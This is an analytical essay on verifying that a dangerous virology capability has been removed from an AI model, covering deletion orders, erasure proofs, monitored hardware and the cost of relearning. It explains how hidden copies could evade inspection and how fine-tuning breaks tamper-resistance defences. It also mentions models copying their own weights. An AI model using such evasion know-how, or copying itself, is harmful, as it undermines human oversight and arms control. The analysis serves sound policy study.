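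*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would put groups of AI chips under international monitoring only if they exceed the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an unmonitored group of 13 could hold a copy of the one-terabyte model in the example. With the weights rounded to 4 bits, four chips would be enough. A monitoring system that had to find every group of four chips would be far more intrusive than the one in the draft.

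The draft relies mainly on preventing large training runs. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, but the article on training has no rule about what happens to the weights. For smaller runs, the international agency may ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. This would help the agency check what the developer had trained, but it would also create another copy to guard.

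### What American regulators accept as proof

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection rules, has already obtained several orders against companies that it accused of collecting personal data improperly. The orders required the companies to delete both the data and the models they had built from it.

| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
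| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | Models developed with its users' face data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Models developed with children's data from its Kurbo app | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (settled 2023, in force 2024) | Photos and videos used for facial recognition, and models derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement, plus any replies from outside recipients |

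The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* in the Everalbum case required the company to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data and to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury. The deletion clause didn't require Everalbum to list the models, publish fingerprints of them or let anyone examine its computers. Everalbum could keep a model that it needed to preserve for another legal reason, such as evidence in a lawsuit, if it described what it was keeping and why. Once that legal need ended, it had 30 days to swear that the model was gone.

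The order did give the FTC ways to follow up. The agency could demand records and further sworn reports on ten days' notice. It could interview staff who agreed to talk, and its representatives could pose as customers or suppliers. These powers are more useful for finding a company that still sells a forbidden model than one that has stored a copy without using it.

The clause in the WW case has almost the same wording, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. WW also paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. The court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022 (FTC, 2022).

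The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid dealt with copies more directly. The company had 60 days to identify everyone outside government who had received the photos, videos or models. It had to tell them to delete the material and confirm in writing, then send any replies to the agency. The deletion clause has no procedure for recipients that don't answer. It also depends on Rite Aid knowing who received copies, which is often the hardest step. Later in 2024 the FTC obtained an order that made the antivirus company Avast delete algorithms derived from its users' browsing data.

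A more recent case shows how little the public may learn about a deletion. The dating site OkCupid gave photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, and Clarifai trained facial-recognition models on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, according to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, the company said that it had also deleted the models built from the data and that no outside party had received the data. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

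There seems to be no public account of anyone inspecting a company's machines to confirm that it had deleted a model. The FTC may order fewer deletions in future. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes commissioner Mark Meador saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he said no option had been ruled out.

Sworn statements are nevertheless a sensible tool inside one country. They work by deterrence. If p is the chance that a lie comes to light, L the cost to the company when it does, and V the value of the secret copy, the threat is enough for a company that only weighs the money when

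p × L > V

If a secret copy is worth $10 million (V) and the chance of discovery is 5 percent (p), the loss from being caught (L) has to exceed $200 million to deter someone from keeping it. V is probably small for a facial-recognition model built for a photo app, while a government might value a weapons-related capability far more highly. Courts can raise p by compelling testimony and protecting former employees who talk, and prison can make L large for the person who signs a false statement. A rival state cannot take that person to court.

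Some developers have promised not to delete their models. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included future research and the possibility that models have interests of their own. An agreement to delete a capability would need an exception to such a promise. A permanent archive would at least give a verifier a declared place to look. The developer could archive the model without the module that holds the capability, but older versions in the same archive would still contain that module.

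### Overwriting a device's memory

A verifier who wants more than a signature can ask for evidence that a particular machine no longer holds the file. One way is a proof of erasure, in which the machine shows that it has filled its storage with something else:

1. The verifier disconnects the machine from all others.
2. It sends the machine enough random numbers to fill all its storage.
3. It then sends one more random number.
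4. The machine returns a hash of the last number followed by all the others.

The extra number arrives last so that the machine cannot hash the data as they stream in and discard each part afterwards. Random numbers also cannot be compressed, so a machine that kept the 20-gigabyte module would have had to discard 20 gigabytes of the new numbers and would have practically no chance of returning the right hash.

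The developer needs to keep the rest of the model, so the verifier could leave it on the machine, check it against the committed block hashes, and fill only the remaining space. At one gigabyte a second, filling a 10-terabyte server takes about 2.8 hours. At a dollar an hour each, 1,000 such servers would cost about $2,800, well within the $480,000 that counts as cheap for the model in the example.

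Researchers developed most of these protocols for small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) builds on work on sensors, embedded controllers and Internet-of-Things devices, where an operator may want to clear out old or malicious code before installing new software. That operator usually knows the hardware and wants the device to be clean, whereas in the example the machine's owner is the suspect and could have altered the hardware.

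The proof depends on knowing how much storage there is. If the owner has hidden a second drive in the case, the machine can fill the declared drive and keep the module on the other. Even ordinary solid-state drives have spare cells that the computer cannot address, often around 7 percent of capacity. On a 10-terabyte drive that is 700 gigabytes, enough for 35 copies of the module, and a developer that rewrote the drive's internal software might be able to use that space. The machine must also be disconnected, or it could store the random numbers elsewhere and fetch them when needed.

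The verifier also has to check all the servers at once, or check them with the network sealed. Otherwise, the developer can move the file to a machine that the verifier has already cleared. Even a successful check shows only what those machines held that day. It cannot detect a copy on an undeclared machine, or one that somebody took off-site the week before.

### Destroying the only key

With encryption, a developer can disable many copies at once. An encryption program scrambles a file with a secret key, typically 32 bytes long, and nobody can read the result without the key. If the developer has only ever stored the module in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every stored copy useless, including forgotten backups and stolen drives. Guessing a 32-byte key is infeasible because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them a second would need more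 than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recognises this method, which it calls cryptographic erase, in its guideline on media sanitisation, revised in 2025. The main conditions are that the owner encrypted the data before writing it to the drive and can find and destroy every copy of the key, including backups. If the data was first stored unencrypted, traces of it may survive. The method mainly serves an owner who wants to reuse or discard a drive safely and has no reason to hide copies of the key.

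Once the encryption key is destroyed, a rival has to worry about hidden copies of 32 bytes rather than of a 20-gigabyte file. The key is much easier to smuggle, since a person can write it on a card as 64 characters. But it is also easier to guard, because a security chip can generate the key internally and use it without ever releasing it. If both sides trusted the chip's design, a crew could crush the chip in front of inspectors, which would be the nearest an AI agreement could come to burning a missile stage. Splitting the key between the two sides, as with the shares of a module, would also prevent either from using it alone.

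Destroying the key to an encrypted module has no effect on readable copies of its weights. GPUs have to decrypt the weights to run or train the model, so readable weights sit in the memory of many GPUs throughout training. Someone could have copied them from there, or before the developer started encrypting. A verifier who sees that a chip has been destroyed also can't confirm that it held the only key.

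### Certified deletion with quantum data

Quantum physics allows the recipient of some data to prove that they kept no usable copy, which is impossible with ordinary files. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam proposed an encryption scheme with this property, called certified deletion, in 2020. It uses particles of light, each of which can carry a bit in either of two ways, say upright or diagonal. Measuring a particle in the right way reveals its bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random answer and destroys the bit.

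In a much simplified version, the sender wants to encrypt the two-bit message 1, 1. It sends four particles that carry the bits 1, 0, 0, 1. The first and third particles are upright and the other two are diagonal, but the recipient does not know which are which. The sender scrambles the message with the upright bits, 1 and 0, by flipping each message bit whose matching upright bit is 1. This gives 0, 1, which the sender also sends.

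If the recipient later learns which particles are upright, it can measure those, get 1 and 0, and recover the message. To delete the message instead, the recipient measures all four particles diagonally and returns the results. The sender checks that the second and fourth results are 0 and 1. The other two results are random, and the measurement has destroyed the bits needed to recover the message, so learning afterwards which particles were upright doesn't help.

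If a recipient cheated by measuring every particle upright, it would learn the unlocking bits but get each diagonal bit right only half the time. With 100 diagonal particles, its chance of passing the check would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The recipient also cannot copy the particles and measure the copies, because unknown quantum states cannot be copied exactly.

Certified deletion doesn't help with model weights, which are ordinary bits. Anyone can copy them without changing them, so measuring one copy reveals nothing about the others. To use certified deletion, a developer would have to hold the module in quantum form from the start. A 20-gigabyte module is 160 billion bits, and current quantum devices can store only a tiny fraction of that, usually for a short time. Holding only the encryption key in quantum form would need far fewer particles. But as soon as the developer used the key, or ran the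 module on ordinary chips, it would have ordinary data that it could copy.

### Weights that never leave monitored hardware

The other approach is to prevent undeclared copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a deployed model's weights inside one highly secure data centre and watching that data centre closely, to monitor every use of the model. If these measures had been in place since the start of training, the verifier would know about every copy and could watch the developer delete each one.

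Inspectors at the gate could not rely on scales, as they did at Votkinsk, because a memory stick weighs a few grams. They would have to search people and control everything that plugs into a machine. The network connection is easier to limit. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the flow of data in and out of groups of chips so that the chips can answer questions but cannot take part in a large training run. A limit of this kind would also slow down theft:

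time to smuggle out a file = size of the file / rate at which data may leave

If the service answers 10,000 people at once, at 20 tokens a second each and two bytes a token, it has to send out 3.2 megabits a second. At that rate, copying out the full one-terabyte model would take 29 days, even if the developer used the whole connection for it, and copying out the 20-gigabyte module would take 14 hours. Concentrating a capability in a small module therefore makes it easier to steal as well as easier to delete. To prevent theft, the verifier would have to check that the outgoing data are answers from the model.

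The choice of training method can make monitoring easier. In SGTM and GRAM, the module trains alongside the rest of the model, so every checkpoint after the early stages contains a partly trained version of it. In the adapter and FlexOlmo designs, the developer finishes the core first and trains the add-on afterwards. Only this second, much smaller stage needs strict monitoring, and it might fit in one room. When training ends, inspectors could watch a crew destroy every drive in the room. This works only if the module never leaves the room, and a developer selling access to it would probably need to run copies on servers in several places.

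Secure hardware has a limited role here. On Nvidia's GPUs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the attestation report identifies the firmware and driver and lets the verifier check that the chip is genuine and in the expected state. Baker and colleagues note that signed records from declared chips do not cover undeclared clusters. Tamper-proof chips that blocked forbidden work would close this gap, because a secret copy would then be useless even to someone who owned the chips. But Baker and colleagues warn that tamper-proofing faces major technical challenges and serious trade-offs, and the chips already in use do not work this way.

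Monitoring also cannot rule out copies made before the first inspector arrived, so a developer can make a credible promise only about models it has yet to train. Barnett adds that the developer itself could use side-channel attacks to get weights out, and that future models might be able to copy their own weights to new servers.

### Closed models and published ones

All of these remedies assume that the developer could, in principle, find every copy. This is at least plausible for a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps in a few data centres, on accounts and drives it controls. A verifier can ask about each account and drive, which can make accidental copies much less likely but cannot rule out a deliberate secret one.

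The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. If it released a new version without the virology module, people could still use the old one. Inspecting the developer's servers would therefore not show that the capability was gone, however little effort it took.

Sharing weights with a few known partners falls in between. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the file from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to show that nobody had copied it. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a response by European privacy specialists to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on anonymous data, takes a similar position. It treats the release of model weights as irreversible, whether the developer publishes them or gives them to a known partner. It concludes that judging their risk depends on evidence gathered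 before the release, and raises the question of how that evidence can allow for attacks that improve later.

The developer therefore has to separate the module containing a dangerous capability and test the rest of the model before anyone outside receives a file. If the complete model is released by mistake or stolen even once, deleting the module afterwards does not remove it from the copies others hold.

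## Retraining: how fast a removed capability can be rebuilt

Even if the rival could be sure that no copy of the virology module survived, the argument would still depend on its fourth premise, that training the virology back into the remaining weights would take longer than others need to notice and respond.

### Breakout time for a bomb and for a model

Nuclear negotiators call this interval breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The idea was central to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the agreement and at least a year under its limits, which they thought was long enough to detect an attempt to build a bomb and act. After the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran expanded its enrichment, the estimates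 fell to a week or two.

Breakout time depends heavily on the stockpile a country starts with, because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Uranium at about 4 percent, the level used in power stations, has already received roughly two-thirds of the work that weapons-grade uranium needs, and uranium at 20 percent has received about nine-tenths. The agreement therefore required Iran to give up 98 percent of its enriched uranium. By contrast, deleting the virology module removes 2 percent of the model, and the rest still includes the general knowledge of language and biology that makes virology quick to learn.

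For a model, breakout time runs from the decision to rebuild until the capability is back:

breakout time = time to gather the data + operations needed / (number of GPUs × operations per second for each GPU)

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. The formula leaves out visibility, which determines how long others take to notice the retraining. A large purchase of chips might attract attention, but a short job on a few machines probably would not. Like the nuclear version, the formula also leaves out the steps needed to make a weapon. A person with a virology model would still need a laboratory, materials and time.

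### How much computing relearning takes

The biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues is a good starting point. After the deletion, their model of 254 million weights needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model. Half of the fine-tuning text was on other subjects, so the model trained on about 184 million tokens in total. They estimate computing with a standard rule of thumb:

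operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients. Relearning therefore took about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, half of them on the biology text. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a tenth of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, relearning would take 47 minutes on one GPU, and the original training would take about 21 hours. Relearning took 350 steps and the original training took 9,689, so relearning needed 3.6 percent as much computation.

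Scaling this up to the example's 500 billion weights requires some assumptions. The example's training run used 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Spread over 24 million GPU-hours, that is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each GPU, a realistic speed for a well-run cluster. The harder question is how the amount of text needed grows with the model. It might stay at 3.6 percent of the original training text, or it might stay at 184 million tokens whatever the model's size:

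| | Full training run | Relearning at 3.6% of the text | Relearning with 184 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GPU-hours | 24 million | 870,000 | 440 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $48 million | $1.7 million | $900 |
| Time on 10,000 GPUs | 100 days | 3.6 days | 3 minutes, on paper |
| Time on 16 GPUs | 171 years | 6 years | 28 hours |

The 3.6 percent estimate is probably too high, because Rathi and Radford found that the share falls as models grow. Shilov and colleagues support the fixed number with research on data poisoning, in which someone plants text to corrupt a model. In that research, the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew.

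But $900 is probably too low. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still resisted retraining after 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, an amount equal to 0.055 percent of their original training text. Retraining the example model with the same proportion would cost about $27,000. A cost in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars seems most plausible, though this extrapolates from models at least 70 times smaller than the example model.

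All these figures measure how well a model predicts text. The ability to give correct and useful answers may take longer to return, and the developer would need time to check that it had returned.

### What an inspector could notice

A developer that wants to regain a removed capability needs only one successful training run, and can then copy the result. The inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant faced a different problem. They did not need to know how quickly the plant could assemble an SS-20, because each missile weighed about 37 tonnes, was more than 16 metres long and had to leave through a gate they watched. One illegal missile would also have added little to Soviet strength, so the Soviets would have had to risk detection dozens of times.

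Relearning is also much harder to detect. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses more than 10 megawatts of electricity, but sixteen GPUs fit in two servers using about 20 kilowatts, which a workshop could supply. Inside the developer's own data centre, a run that restores virology would look much like everyday fine-tuning, and an inspector would have to know what text the run was using to tell them apart.

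Even monthly checks, the most frequent that the IAEA schedules, could easily come too late. On the highest estimate in the table, a developer could rebuild the capability in less than four days with 10,000 GPUs, or in 36 days with 1,000. In the slower case, a monthly check would leave less than a week to respond.

Most proposals to limit AI development rely on chip controls, which would help in some cases. Barnett notes that a handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and that a few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Governments could track new chips and move existing ones into monitored sites. But a ban on training runs above a certain size would not catch relearning, which on the lowest estimate takes less than one fifty-thousandth of the original run's operations.

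Barnett also discusses limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, because he is concerned about distributed training, in which someone splits a large run over many small clusters. The limit might be more useful against relearning, since the model in the example takes up a terabyte before any training starts. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times the size of the weights, so a cheat would probably need longer than the 28 hours in the table. A smaller model would fit easily in that memory.

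### Where the missing knowledge could come from

If computing is cheap, good data may be the main constraint on retraining. O'Brien and colleagues expect this for outside attackers, because the expertise to assemble dangerous texts may be much harder to find than the expertise needed for the fairly harmless WMDP test. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of fine-tuning on it.

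This constraint hardly applies to the developer, which already has a suitable collection because it had to label virology texts throughout its training data to train a virology module. An agreement could require it to delete the collection too, but that raises the same problem of hidden copies. The developer could also easily rebuild the collection by running its classifier over the general data again.

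A developer or an outsider could also train the model on another model's answers, which researchers call distillation. Rathi and Radford describe earlier work in which researchers made removal more thorough by training a new model from scratch on the outputs of one whose unwanted capability they had suppressed. The new model performed like one trained only on harmless data. Presumably distillation can also restore a capability, so training on the answers of a model that still responds to virology questions would transfer some of its virology knowledge. A company can watch its own service for customers who collect answers in bulk, but nobody can watch what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

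Removing virology from a model does little to keep the knowledge from people who can already get it from a public model of similar ability, since they would not need to train anything. The original Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, answered 83.2 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly in tests by Jin and colleagues, with fewer than a tenth as many weights as the model in the example.

The benefit lasts only until such a model exists. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by several months. A much stronger model might still be worth controlling for longer, because it could do more with the same facts. But a user could copy facts from the weaker model into the stronger one's prompt. No test seems to have measured how much this would help with a dangerous task.

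### Cheaper training each year

Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach any given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the factor is g, then after t years

cost = cost today / gᵗ

At the lower rate, the $48 million training run in the example would cost about $1.8 million after three years, about the same as the highest estimate for relearning today, and it would produce a complete new model with virology included. At the higher rate, it would cost $800,000 after one year. Both rates are estimates for training from scratch, so they may not apply to fine-tuning. But removal becomes less useful even if fine-tuning never gets cheaper, because eventually anyone who could have retrained the old model can afford to train a new one.

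Sixteen GPUs running for a year provide about 140,000 GPU-hours, and the example's training run takes 171 times as many. If the GPU-hours needed to train an equally capable model fell by a factor of 3 a year, those sixteen GPUs could train one within a year after about 4.7 years of progress. At a factor of 60 a year, they could do so after 15 months. Progress might not continue at either rate for that long. A narrower range would make planning much easier.

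Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since governments cannot make researchers forget a method. He thinks a long-lasting agreement would probably need limits on research into more capable AI, perhaps with regular interviews of the fairly small number of people able to advance it. These limits would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Because algorithms keep improving, a breakout time calculated when a promise to remove one capability is signed would need regular revision.

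### Training weights to resist fine-tuning

A developer may be able to lengthen breakout time by making the model itself slow to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this by pushing against a subject throughout the original training, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web text. A classifier first removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of all the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers then took one step on the most medical quarter of the removed text, in the direction that made the model worse at predicting it:

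new w = old w + (learning rate) × (slope for w)

This is gradient ascent, the ordinary update with its minus sign changed to a plus. In the earlier example of a neuron with two weights, ordinary training raised the first weight from 0.5 to 0.57. An ascent step of the same size would lower it to 0.43 and increase the error. The ordinary steps between ascent steps keep the model good at everything else.

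The researchers then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database. They counted how many million tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Model size (weights) | Filtered documents | Filtered tokens | Filtered documents, then RMU | Filtered documents with ascent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
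| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, relearning took 20 times as much text after filtering plus the ascent steps as after filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Loss on general text rose by only 0.01 compared with the unfiltered model. Loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

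The protection is still weak in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about as much text as a few hundred research papers, and by the same rule of thumb the model could train on them in about two minutes at 10¹⁴ operations a second. Glarou and Jaggi put this at 0.010 percent of the tokens in the original training and acknowledge that such budgets are small. The share fell as the models grew, from about 0.017 percent for their smallest model. Even if it stayed at 0.010 percent, relearning in the example would take a billion tokens and cost $4,800.

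The researchers probably also set an easy target. Medical papers look different from educational web pages, so even the unfiltered models had little training in predicting them, and a filtered model could catch up by learning their style. When the researchers continued the fine-tuning to 0.08 percent of the training tokens, the models with ascent steps still did worse on medical exam questions than the filtered models. By then they did no better or worse than the token-filtered ones. This suggests that a model can regain the ability to predict medical papers well before it regains medical knowledge.

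An inspector should not assume that a higher loss after removal means a capability will be harder to rebuild. Training programs usually keep running averages of each weight's past slopes to steady the updates. In the same study, when the ordinary steps and the ascent steps shared these averages, a model of 224 million weights ended up with a medical loss 25 above that of the unfiltered model. With separate averages, the rise was only 8. But the model with the higher loss was easier to retrain, needing 2.5 times as much text as a filtered model, compared with 3.4 times for the model with separate averages. Nearly all of its extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

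Resistance to relearning also makes the relearning ratio harder to interpret. The largest model with ascent steps has a ratio of about 20 relative to a filtered model, although a ratio of one was supposed to indicate removal. At the smallest size, ascent steps slowed relearning even when the medical text had stayed in the training data, so a dishonest developer could use them to pass the relearning test without removing the text.

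The method is designed to guard against people who receive a finished model. It cannot prevent the developer from keeping a checkpoint from before the ascent steps or repeating the training without them. Glarou and Jaggi did not test it on a model with a deletable module, and they list a comparison with SGTM as a next step.

### What outside testers have found

Nobody seems to have tested these models independently yet, and earlier claims of resistance have often failed under outside testing. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, researchers who propose defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Other teams needed only several hundred steps to break the best defences.

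Hossain and colleagues built a common test for such defences. They ran nine types of attack on 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion weights in the main tests, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had modified to resist attack. A scoring program rated how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than 10 percent, because a badly damaged model is of little use even if it complies with every request.

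For every model, including the strengthened versions, at least one attack raised the compliance score above 0.74. The strengthened versions' defences against fine-tuning had therefore largely failed.

These tests measure whether a model refuses requests, not whether it has the knowledge. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal quickly because the answer is still in the weights. A model that never learned virology has no such answer, so filtering and localisation may hold up better than these defences did. The results are still a reason to distrust a developer that has tried only a few attacks on its own model, because a defence that withstands fine-tuning at one learning rate can fail when someone searches through forty settings.

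Outside testers rarely have much published evidence to start from. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not describe any tests of this kind. The only exception it found is gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned adversarially before release. The paper also warns that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. One of the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues fits that cost, at $68 under the price assumed here, but it took hours.

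### Who is still held back

The best argument for removal is that many people who might misuse a model could not restore the missing capability. Someone who downloads a public model and asks it questions gets much less help if its virology knowledge has been removed. To restore that knowledge, they would need suitable texts, some engineering skill and a way to tell whether the retrained model's answers are right. A model trained on poor texts may give fluent but wrong answers, and a person who needs its help with virology would have trouble noticing.

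Shilov and colleagues present their method as one of several layers of defence, and it makes sense in that role. Even if removal only means that people must spend tens of thousands of dollars to rebuild a capability they could otherwise download for free, it probably stops many of them. How many is unknown, because no study in this area seems to have measured who gives up and at what cost.

A developer that rebuilds the capability also has to break its promise deliberately. Someone must collect the data, start the training run and store the result, and other employees may find out. That gives whistleblowers and courts evidence they would not have if the capability had simply stayed in the model.

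A state could rebuild a removed capability much more easily than an individual, because it can employ virologists and probably has enough chips for relearning even under strict limits. Removal might delay a state by a few days or weeks, and outsiders would not reliably notice when relearning began.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm. By this standard, deleting the module may not change the model's status. If a state can restore the capability in a week, other states have to treat the remaining 98 percent of the model as nearly as dangerous as the whole. Barnett acknowledges that his remedy, preventing the training of such models, is less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance.

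Removal does not seem to make it much easier for states to monitor each other, which might otherwise have been a reason to do it. Monitors have to find every group of chips large enough to run the complete model if the module exists, or to retrain the rest of the model if the developer has deleted it. For a model of 500 billion weights, either task might take a few dozen chips.
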